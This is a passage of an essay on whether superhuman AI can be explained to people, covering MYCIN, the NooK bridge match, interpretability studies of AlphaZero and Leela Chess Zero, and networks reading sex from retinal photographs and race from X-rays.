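No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the project's own history, gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. The chapter adds that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers preferred to work on a new system.

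MYCIN's developers stopped work on it in 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made its advice badly out of date, because somebody had to add every new drug by hand. Poor explanations do not seem to have been the problem. In the group's later survey, doctors rated it most important that a program giving medical advice be able to explain its reasoning, and MYCIN could do this.

MYCIN's builders concluded that rules could do more than they had expected. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that simple rules and backward reasoning were enough to reach expert level, and that the difficulties with larger rule sets lay mainly in building and maintaining them. This counts against Cheng's view that the obstacle is one of principle. But the chapter also says that the method suits narrow problems, in which a limited vocabulary can describe every case and the answers come from a list drawn up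 in advance, such as MYCIN's list of 120 organisms. Conversation has no such list, so MYCIN's success gives little reason to expect that anyone could write out an LLM's abilities as rules by hand.

### NooK's match in Paris

NooK, a bridge program from the French company NukkAI, has a better claim than MYCIN to have outperformed the best people. Bridge is a card game for two pairs of players, each player holding 13 cards. The pairs first bid to set the contract, which fixes how many rounds, called tricks, one pair must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. Each player then plays one card per trick, and the best card wins. One member of the pair that won the bidding, the declarer, plays both that pair's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table.

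In March 2022 eight world champions played 800 deals in Paris, in 80 sets of ten. According to an account of the match on Pocket, the organisers set every contract at three no trumps instead of having the players bid, so the declarer had to win nine of the 13 tricks without a trump suit. The champions played as declarer against two robots, and NooK played the same deals against the same robots, which removed much of the luck. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that NooK scored higher in 67 of the 80 sets. The final totals were 6,147 for NooK and 5,238 for the champions.

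*Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) quotes two objections from Noam Brown, an AI researcher at Meta. NooK did not do the bidding, which Brown calls the hardest part of bridge, and it never played against people, who, unlike a fixed robot, adapt to their opponents.

The robots were also weaker than the champions, and the player who does best against weak opponents may not be the best player. The adversary that beats KataGo, for example, loses to human amateurs. Nothing suggests that NooK relied on a similar trick against the robots, but the match could not have shown whether it did. NooK was superhuman at playing three no trumps as declarer against those two robots. According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), no program was known to consistently outperform top players at the whole game as of June 2024.

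### Could NooK explain its play?

NukkAI did not publish how NooK works, but *Bridge to Explainable AI* offers a reconstruction from press reports and the company's research papers. Human experts first listed types of situation, based on features such as the number of cards in each suit. For each type, the developers generated deals and had a solver play them with all four hands visible. They then trained a neural network to copy the solver's choices without seeing the opponents' cards. NooK used these networks for the first few tricks.

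After that, NooK probably combined two estimates. It used probabilistic logic, in which rules lead to conclusions with stated probabilities, to estimate how likely each card was to win the current trick. It also dealt the hidden cards at random many times, in ways consistent with what it knew, to estimate how many later tricks it could win.

A person can follow an explanation such as "this card usually wins the trick and leaves eight more to come", but the networks that choose the opening cards don't produce such explanations. If the reconstruction is right, only part of NooK is made of readable rules, and the unreadable part handles the opening, which has the most possibilities.

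Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, called NooK a breakthrough for "white box" AI. He said a white-box system can explain its decisions in a game to people. His opinion is not independent, because his research group developed the kind of logic programming that NooK uses.

The match in Paris tested only NooK's results. Thomas Bessis, one of the champions, told reporters that at times "we don't understand why the AI is playing better than us". Independent commentators said little about NooK's explanations. David Beavan of the Alan Turing Institute made a general point, that explaining decisions is one of the best ways for AI to win people's trust. No outside expert seems to have published a comparison of NooK's explanations with what it computes. Nor does any seem to have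 published a test of whether players improve by reading the explanations, which Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require.

Muggleton's group planned to apply the same methods to bidding, but NukkAI's business moved into other fields. Milken Institute's *Jean-Baptiste Fantun*, a profile of the company's chief executive, mentions products for planning operations and combining data from different sources, with contracts in transport, logistics and defence. Defense Advancement's *Thales and NukkAI Partner to Develop Solution for Military Applications* reports that the defence company Thales planned to use the technology to sort through intelligence for military analysts.

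### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

MYCIN and NooK are only two programs, and researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate in general. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her case is strongest for tabular data, where each column holds a meaningful fact such as a person's age or income. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

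Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the formula secret. A few if-then rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven widely used alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and readability. The readable models were generalised additive models, which draw a separate curve for the effect of each input and add the effects up. But in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues reported that a large pre-trained neural network clearly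 outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. So a readable model may match the usual alternatives and still perform worse than the newest network.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself. A readable rule can use a person's age, but a rule about the brightness of the 4,000th pixel would be useless. The model first has to build meaningful features, such as an ear or the subject of a sentence, and neural networks do this far better than rules that people write. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show similar parts of training images as the reasons for a decision, and they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so only the last part of the process is readable.

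In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues measured how much capability language models lose when they are made easier to understand. They trained small models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace. This made the mechanisms easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them understandable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Present methods do sacrifice capability, but the improvement with size is hard to reconcile with Cheng's claim that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same.

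## AlphaZero: teaching a chess program's ideas to grandmasters

Doctors supplied MYCIN's rules, so the program was unlikely to contain ideas that were new to medicine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It plays far better than any person. If people can find ideas inside its network and learn to use them, they will have explained part of a superhuman ability that nobody designed.

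### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Like KataGo, AlphaZero uses a neural network to give each possible move a probability and estimate the game's result, and it looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. The network's input is the current position and the seven before it.

In each round, the search follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable or that have done well in earlier rounds. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the average for every move on the line. Suppose the network rates a natural move 60% probable and a queen sacrifice 5%. Most early rounds will explore the natural move. But if the few rounds that try the sacrifice keep reaching good positions, later rounds will try it more often. AlphaZero plays the move explored in the most rounds, which may be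 the sacrifice.

The network starts with random weights, so the first training games are nonsense. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. The search usually picks slightly better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network in turn improves the search.

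AlphaZero is superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) when its neural network is combined with search. The network alone is weaker, but it contains everything the program learned in training, so most researchers have studied the network.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Some concepts were simple facts about a position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others were scores for features such as king safety, which the team took from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function.

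The researchers used a probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept from the activations in one layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for which they knew the answers, and tested the probe on new positions. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could learn to recognise the concept by itself, regardless of whether the network did. For the same reason, they penalised probes that used many of the layer's 16,384 activations. They also tried to predict the concepts directly from the raw list of pieces and squares, and to predict random numbers from the activations.

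Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw position, so the network had partly computed them. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Several concepts about pawns, however, were hard to read from any layer.

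The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of the result. The value of the pieces began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces after about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn from books. Before seeing these measurements, Kramnik looked at games between versions from different stages of training, and his impressions fit the measurements well. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued the pieces only crudely, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

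Some of the network's preferences seem to have no chess reason. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four training runs settled on one standard reply, with a probability of about 90%, and the other two settled on a different one. According to chess theory, the two replies are about equally good. The best explanation for why a particular copy of AlphaZero prefers its reply may be that its training began from different random numbers.

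### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can pick out information about a concept from inside the network, but not that the network uses that information. The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the concept. A probe for "the king is in danger" might instead measure how many enemy pieces are nearby, and it would still score well on new positions if the two usually occur together. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their evidence as correlation rather than causation.

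Failure to read human concepts in a network is also ambiguous. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

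That may be right, but McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop for a few concepts in AlphaZero and suggested two more ordinary explanations, neither of which requires a concept that people could never grasp. The network may use a concept in an early layer and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

### Looking ahead without a search

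Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing how the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the search and asked whether the network alone considers future moves or only recognises positions that look promising.

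In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player finds the knight move by seeing the rook move that follows. If Leela's network does something similar, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this directly.

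They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the combination no longer worked. Then they ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations for h4 in one layer with those from the altered position. They repeated this on about 22,500 difficult puzzles, each time replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for the most important unrelated square would reduce it only to about 37%.

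They also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to the landing square of the first. Setting one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million similar ones in the network, to zero would reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

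This is much better evidence than a probe alone could give, but it covers only part of how the network plays. The researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. They followed only one line of play and could not write down the full procedure. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth. There were also signs that the network compares alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. But the components involved varied considerably with the type of position.

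### When the network finds the move and plays another

Knowing that a network looks ahead is not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers into the last stage of the network, which turns activations into move probabilities. This showed which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one.

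The network chose the wrong move in these puzzles even though it was looking ahead. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them, they found the usual information about future moves, and it still affected the output. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the result was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

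Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They found the change in the activations that makes the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

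An observer who knew about the look-ahead but not about the caution would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Adding the caution made the explanation more useful, although the researchers still cannot say exactly how the network implements it. The flaw is in the network. With enough search, the superhuman program, Leela, finds the right moves in these puzzles too.

### Finding ideas that people do not have

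These studies all looked for things that chess players already understand, such as king safety or thinking a few moves ahead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find concepts that people did not have and teach them to some of the world's best players. They could not use an ordinary probe, because people can't label examples of a concept they don't know.

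The researchers instead used AlphaZero's choices. In a given position, its search selects one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a set of weights, one for each activation in a layer, that gave every position in the selected line a higher score than the matching position in a rejected line. These weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a position's score measures how far it lies in that direction. Many directions would meet this condition, so they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero.

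The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was somewhat stronger than the other, so the disagreements between them were a good place to look for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

This produced many directions, but some stood for familiar ideas and others fitted only a single position. The researchers first kept only the concepts they could teach to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

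The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. The 19th layer had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something the human games lacked. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

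The novelty filter compares games, but people may know ideas that rarely appear in their games. A grandmaster might understand a manoeuvre and never get the chance to play it. A concept that passes the filter is probably unusual in human chess, but someone may still have thought of it before.

### One pawn on h6

In one position from a surviving concept, the grandmaster studying it wanted to put a bishop on e3. This is a natural move because it brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

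The two positions are now identical except that Black's pawn stands on h6. White seems to have given Black a free move. But the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and this becomes important a few moves later:

| White | Black | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6 | Black drives the bishop away |
| Bishop to e3 | Castles | Black's king moves behind the weakened pawns |
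| Knight captures on d4 | Pawn recaptures | The players exchange pieces in the centre |
| Queen captures the pawn on d4 | Knight to g4 | The knight's move exposes White's queen to a bishop |
| Pawn captures the knight | Bishop captures the queen | White lets the queen go |
| Bishop recaptures on d4 | | White has a bishop and a knight for the queen |

By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six. White has no immediate checkmate and continues bringing out pieces, but stands better because the pawn is on h6. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

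Any serious player can follow this explanation, and both provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. The grandmaster was surprised by how far in advance AlphaZero provoked weaknesses to prepare the queen sacrifice. On this concept, the grandmaster found none of the four moves before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four in new positions afterwards.

### What the grandmasters learned

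Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. They then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the positions between the first and last stages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
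|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

There are no scores for the middle stage, when the players could see the answers. The published table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports, six percentage points, fits 7 of 16. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the score as 44%, which also fits 7 of 16.

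All four players improved, but the fourth found only one more move than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far off the average might be by chance) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because given the numbers of rises and falls it must be at least 0.3. The result is still evidence that the players learned, but weaker evidence than the paper suggests, and the researchers themselves call it a proof of concept.

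It is harder to say what the players learned, because the study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply realise that the natural move is usually wrong in this test and start looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players this strong, who look for non-obvious moves all the time.

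In the experiment with AI students, those that trained on a concept's positions improved at that concept. But they also did better on random positions than students that had trained on random positions. The selected positions may therefore teach something general about strong play as well as the concept, and the same could be true for people. Comparing the grandmasters with a group that studied random positions would have helped to separate the two effects.

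An answer in this test was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how well the players could predict a superhuman program. The players improved from predicting a quarter of its moves to nearly half, in positions selected because its ideas were unusual. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, since they still missed more than half.

### Learning without a description

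The grandmasters saw example positions and AlphaZero's lines, and wrote down their own thoughts. They never received a description of any concept or a label showing which positions belonged together. One player explained that a move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". So the players could explain individual moves, at least after seeing the continuation.

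Nobody has explained the concepts themselves nearly as well. The concept with the bishop move has a second position, in which White prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept in terms of using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, which would fit a large part of good chess. They describe another concept as moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that this oversimplifies it.

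They also measured how the first concept relates to concepts that already have names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links don't define the concept. A short description may exist that nobody has found, or the direction may combine several ideas that AlphaZero's network happens to compute together, in which case no short description would fit.

Michie wanted explicit statements from machines, but AlphaZero's lines of play are closer to a coach's exercises, which chess players often learn from. A grandmaster who absorbs a pattern this way can use it but may be unable to say when it applies, just as the doctors behind MYCIN followed rules they could not justify. This is enough to win games, but it is less useful for checking whether a program's reasons are good, because the grandmaster has learned to make the same choice as the program without learning what that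 choice depends on.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

The chess experiment was very small, with four people studying a few dozen positions, but professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and compared that with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

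Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these new moves were more likely than before to be good. Players were probably not just copying each other, since a move is new only the first time somebody plays it. But a player could still have memorised a new move while studying with a program at home, without understanding it.

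This study has no control group either, because every professional could use the programs at about the same time. Other changes in training may account for part of the improvement. A program also scored the play, so players could score better without playing better by copying program choices that make no difference to the game. But the programs win because most of their choices are good, so this can hardly explain all of the improvement.

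Learning a program's ideas has not brought people close to its strength. Even in training, AlphaZero runs 800 rounds of search before each move. A grandmaster who has learned to consider a quiet bishop move still has to calculate whether the sacrifice behind it works in that particular position. In the position with the pawn on h6, one square makes the difference between a better game and a lost one. After years of study with superhuman programs, the world's top-ranked Go player still needed a handicap to beat KataGo.

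## Retinal photographs and X-rays: seeing what doctors cannot

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero were already superb at chess, but in medicine, neural networks have learned to read things from images that doctors could not read at all. Specialists were surprised that networks could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. Both abilities are easy to score because the answer is in the patient's records. This avoids the problem Manheim describes, in which doctors have to grade a system that detects more than they can.

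### A patient's sex from the back of the eye

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows blood vessels branching out from the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained neural networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex.

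They scored these predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that, given a randomly chosen man's photograph and a randomly chosen woman's, the network rates the man's as more likely to be male. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The networks scored 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from a British research project and on 999 patients from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. When other researchers later showed such pairs to 26 ophthalmologists, the doctors did no better than chance.

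Poplin and colleagues also made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, but they did not show which features of the disc the prediction relied on. The maps also came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate, so they may not faithfully explain the networks that scored 0.97.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported an AUC of 0.93 and noted that clinicians were "currently unaware" of distinct differences between men's and women's retinas.

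### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find such differences and teach them. They trained their own network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. They then made attention maps and edited photographs to raise the network's confidence that an eye was a man's or a woman's. The "male" versions had extra tube-like shapes that resembled thick blood vessels, and the optic disc stood out more sharply.

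The researchers treated these pictures as a source of ideas, not as an explanation. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes that they could measure, such as men's vessels having more branching points. They then measured these in 100 new photographs of real eyes, without using the network, and nine were statistically significant. In another 400 photographs, five of those nine were significant again. Men's retinal vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side. The ring around the optic disc was also darker in men.

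The differences are small. In the first set, men averaged 371 branching points and women 327, but in the larger set the averages were 349 and 333. Individuals of the same sex commonly differed by 50 or more. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone comparing a man's eye with a woman's would be right about 58% of the time by always guessing that the one with more branching points was the man's.

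The researchers then tested the 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs, one man's eye and one woman's, and chose the man's. They then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the answers, and took the test again. An AUC is also a share of pairs, so one can roughly compare people with networks, although they did not all judge the same photographs:

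| Who or what judged the pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| People without experience before training | 52% |
| People without experience after training | 66% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, on two test sets | 66% and 73% |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 97% |

People therefore did nearly as well as the network that had inspired the lesson, but that network was weak, trained on about 1/540 as many images as Poplin and colleagues used. Nobody has explained the stronger networks' additional ability in this way. They may measure the same features more precisely, or use features that the weaker network did not learn.

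What the participants learned is also uncertain. No group practised with the answers but without the presentation, so some of the improvement may come from cues that people noticed for themselves. The researchers confirmed that the five differences exist in eyes, but not that the network uses them. They did not, for instance, change only the number of branching points in a photograph and check whether the network's answer changed.

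Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long experience. In both cases, the hard part was finding the distinguishing feature. Once somebody had identified and explained it for the chicks, novices did about as well as professionals.

### Race from X-rays

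Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Even so, the networks scored AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from a collection the networks had not been trained on. The method also worked on X-rays of the hand and neck, and less well on mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81.

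Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that race was significantly easier to recover from the model than from the radiologists' readings.

Gichoya and colleagues looked for the cue in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected cue alone, and they removed or hid a cue and tested whether the network could still do it. These are some of the results, which compare with 0.97 for ordinary chest X-rays from one of the collections:

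| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-rays with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Training data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |

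The network's ability did not depend on any one part of the image either. It usually scored nearly as well with only a ninth of the picture, and it still did better than chance when the researchers shrank the X-ray to four pixels by four. It also performed well after they filtered out everything except fine texture, which left an image that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as an X-ray.

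The team concluded that it could not isolate any feature responsible, though the score of 0.75 in the table suggests that disease may contribute. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the score.

### How the hospital took the picture

Gichoya and colleagues considered whether hospitals might X-ray patients of different races differently. They thought this unlikely, partly because the models could still identify race when the images came from a single hospital or type of machine. In two of their collections, all patients had also gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

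That presumption now looks doubtful. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that William Lotter's 2024 work identified technical factors as major contributors to the ability. One is the view, the direction in which the rays pass through the chest. They usually enter through the back if the patient can stand, and often through the front if the patient is too ill to leave the bed. If hospitals X-ray one racial group in bed more often than another, the view carries information about race even if the groups' bodies do not differ.

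*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. The system attributed the models' ability to separate racial groups to how the images were taken, not to anatomy, which is similar to Lotter's conclusion. This would be weak evidence by itself, because in a test on differences that radiologists had verified, the system's first suggestion was right only 47% of the time.

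In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring how much of the ability is explained. They discarded the picture and kept only the number of pixels of each shade of grey. From these counts, a simple type of model predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. That is a little over half of the way from guessing (0.5) to 0.97, but AUCs aren't additive, so shades of grey don't necessarily account for half of the ability. The shades themselves also need explaining, since both the machine's settings and the patient's build affect them.

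*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other hospitals. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals. They seemed to rely on factors already known to differ between racial groups.

Nobody could explain how networks read these details from retinal photographs in 2017 or from X-rays in 2022, but that reflected only what people had found out by then. Researchers have since found five differences in retinal photographs that almost anyone can learn in 15 minutes, though these leave most of the best networks' accuracy unexplained. For X-rays, they have found likely sources of the information the networks use, but nobody seems to have turned them into something a radiologist can see. The unexplained remainder may be the truly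 superhuman part, as a defender of the impossibility claim could argue, but the progress on the retina came from one small study with a weak network, which is too little evidence to show where the limit lies.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Hospitals have to decide which AI systems to use before complete explanations of them are available. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

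Some philosophers hold that an accurate system needs no explanation, a view that Buijsman (2026) sets out and then argues against in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London points out that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work. Doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades, for example, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. If doctors choose a less accurate program because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

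The comparison with drugs is fair, but a measured accuracy only holds for patients like those in the test. The retinal network that scored 0.93 was right for 86.5% of photographs from its original source and 78.6% of photographs from an eye clinic. At the clinic, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The researchers had to discover this failure by testing because they did not know which features the network used. Somebody who knew the features might have predicted it.

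Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a reliable system must fit what experts know as well as score well on tests. By this standard, a program that rated criminality from faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well. The condition excludes some nonsense, but it would also have counted against the retina networks in 2017, when experts had little reason to think that retinal photographs showed a patient's sex.

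Buijsman's main objection is that a program's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a program that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the program's. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a program that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort when using the more accurate one.

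These results refute the idea that accuracy alone guarantees good outcomes. They do not show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI outputs usually fall short. Buijsman therefore proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the program. For example, a radiologist could let an opaque program point to a suspicious shadow, but would need to give medical reasons for ordering a biopsy. This proposal is sensible where people can see what the program has found, but it would forbid acting on findings that no doctor can see, where a superhuman program would be most useful.

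### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose asking for a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from the reasons that make the act right. Suppose a man gives blood to get a free test for an infection he thinks he has. His motive explains the act but does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

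Popular explanation tools are supposed to provide the first kind of reason. They fit a simple formula to a network's behaviour near one case. From this formula, a rejected applicant might learn that a higher income would have secured the loan. But the formula changes from one applicant to the next and does not describe what the network did. Babic and colleagues regard such explanations as rationalisations.

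People can justify an algorithm's decision without knowing how its network works. If an algorithm puts a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney, the hospital can ask how urgently each patient needs one, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and whether the order follows a rule against considering race. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

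They also argue that understanding does not guarantee trust. In their example, a transparent algorithm ranks patients for organs by all the right factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who reads the algorithm will trust it less, but that is a good reason to read it. If an opaque network had the same quirk, a review of its results would reveal it only if someone thought to sort the patients by car. The theorists' advice to explain only what matters could also leave the quirk hidden, unless someone already suspected that the car mattered.

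### Hidden cues and bias

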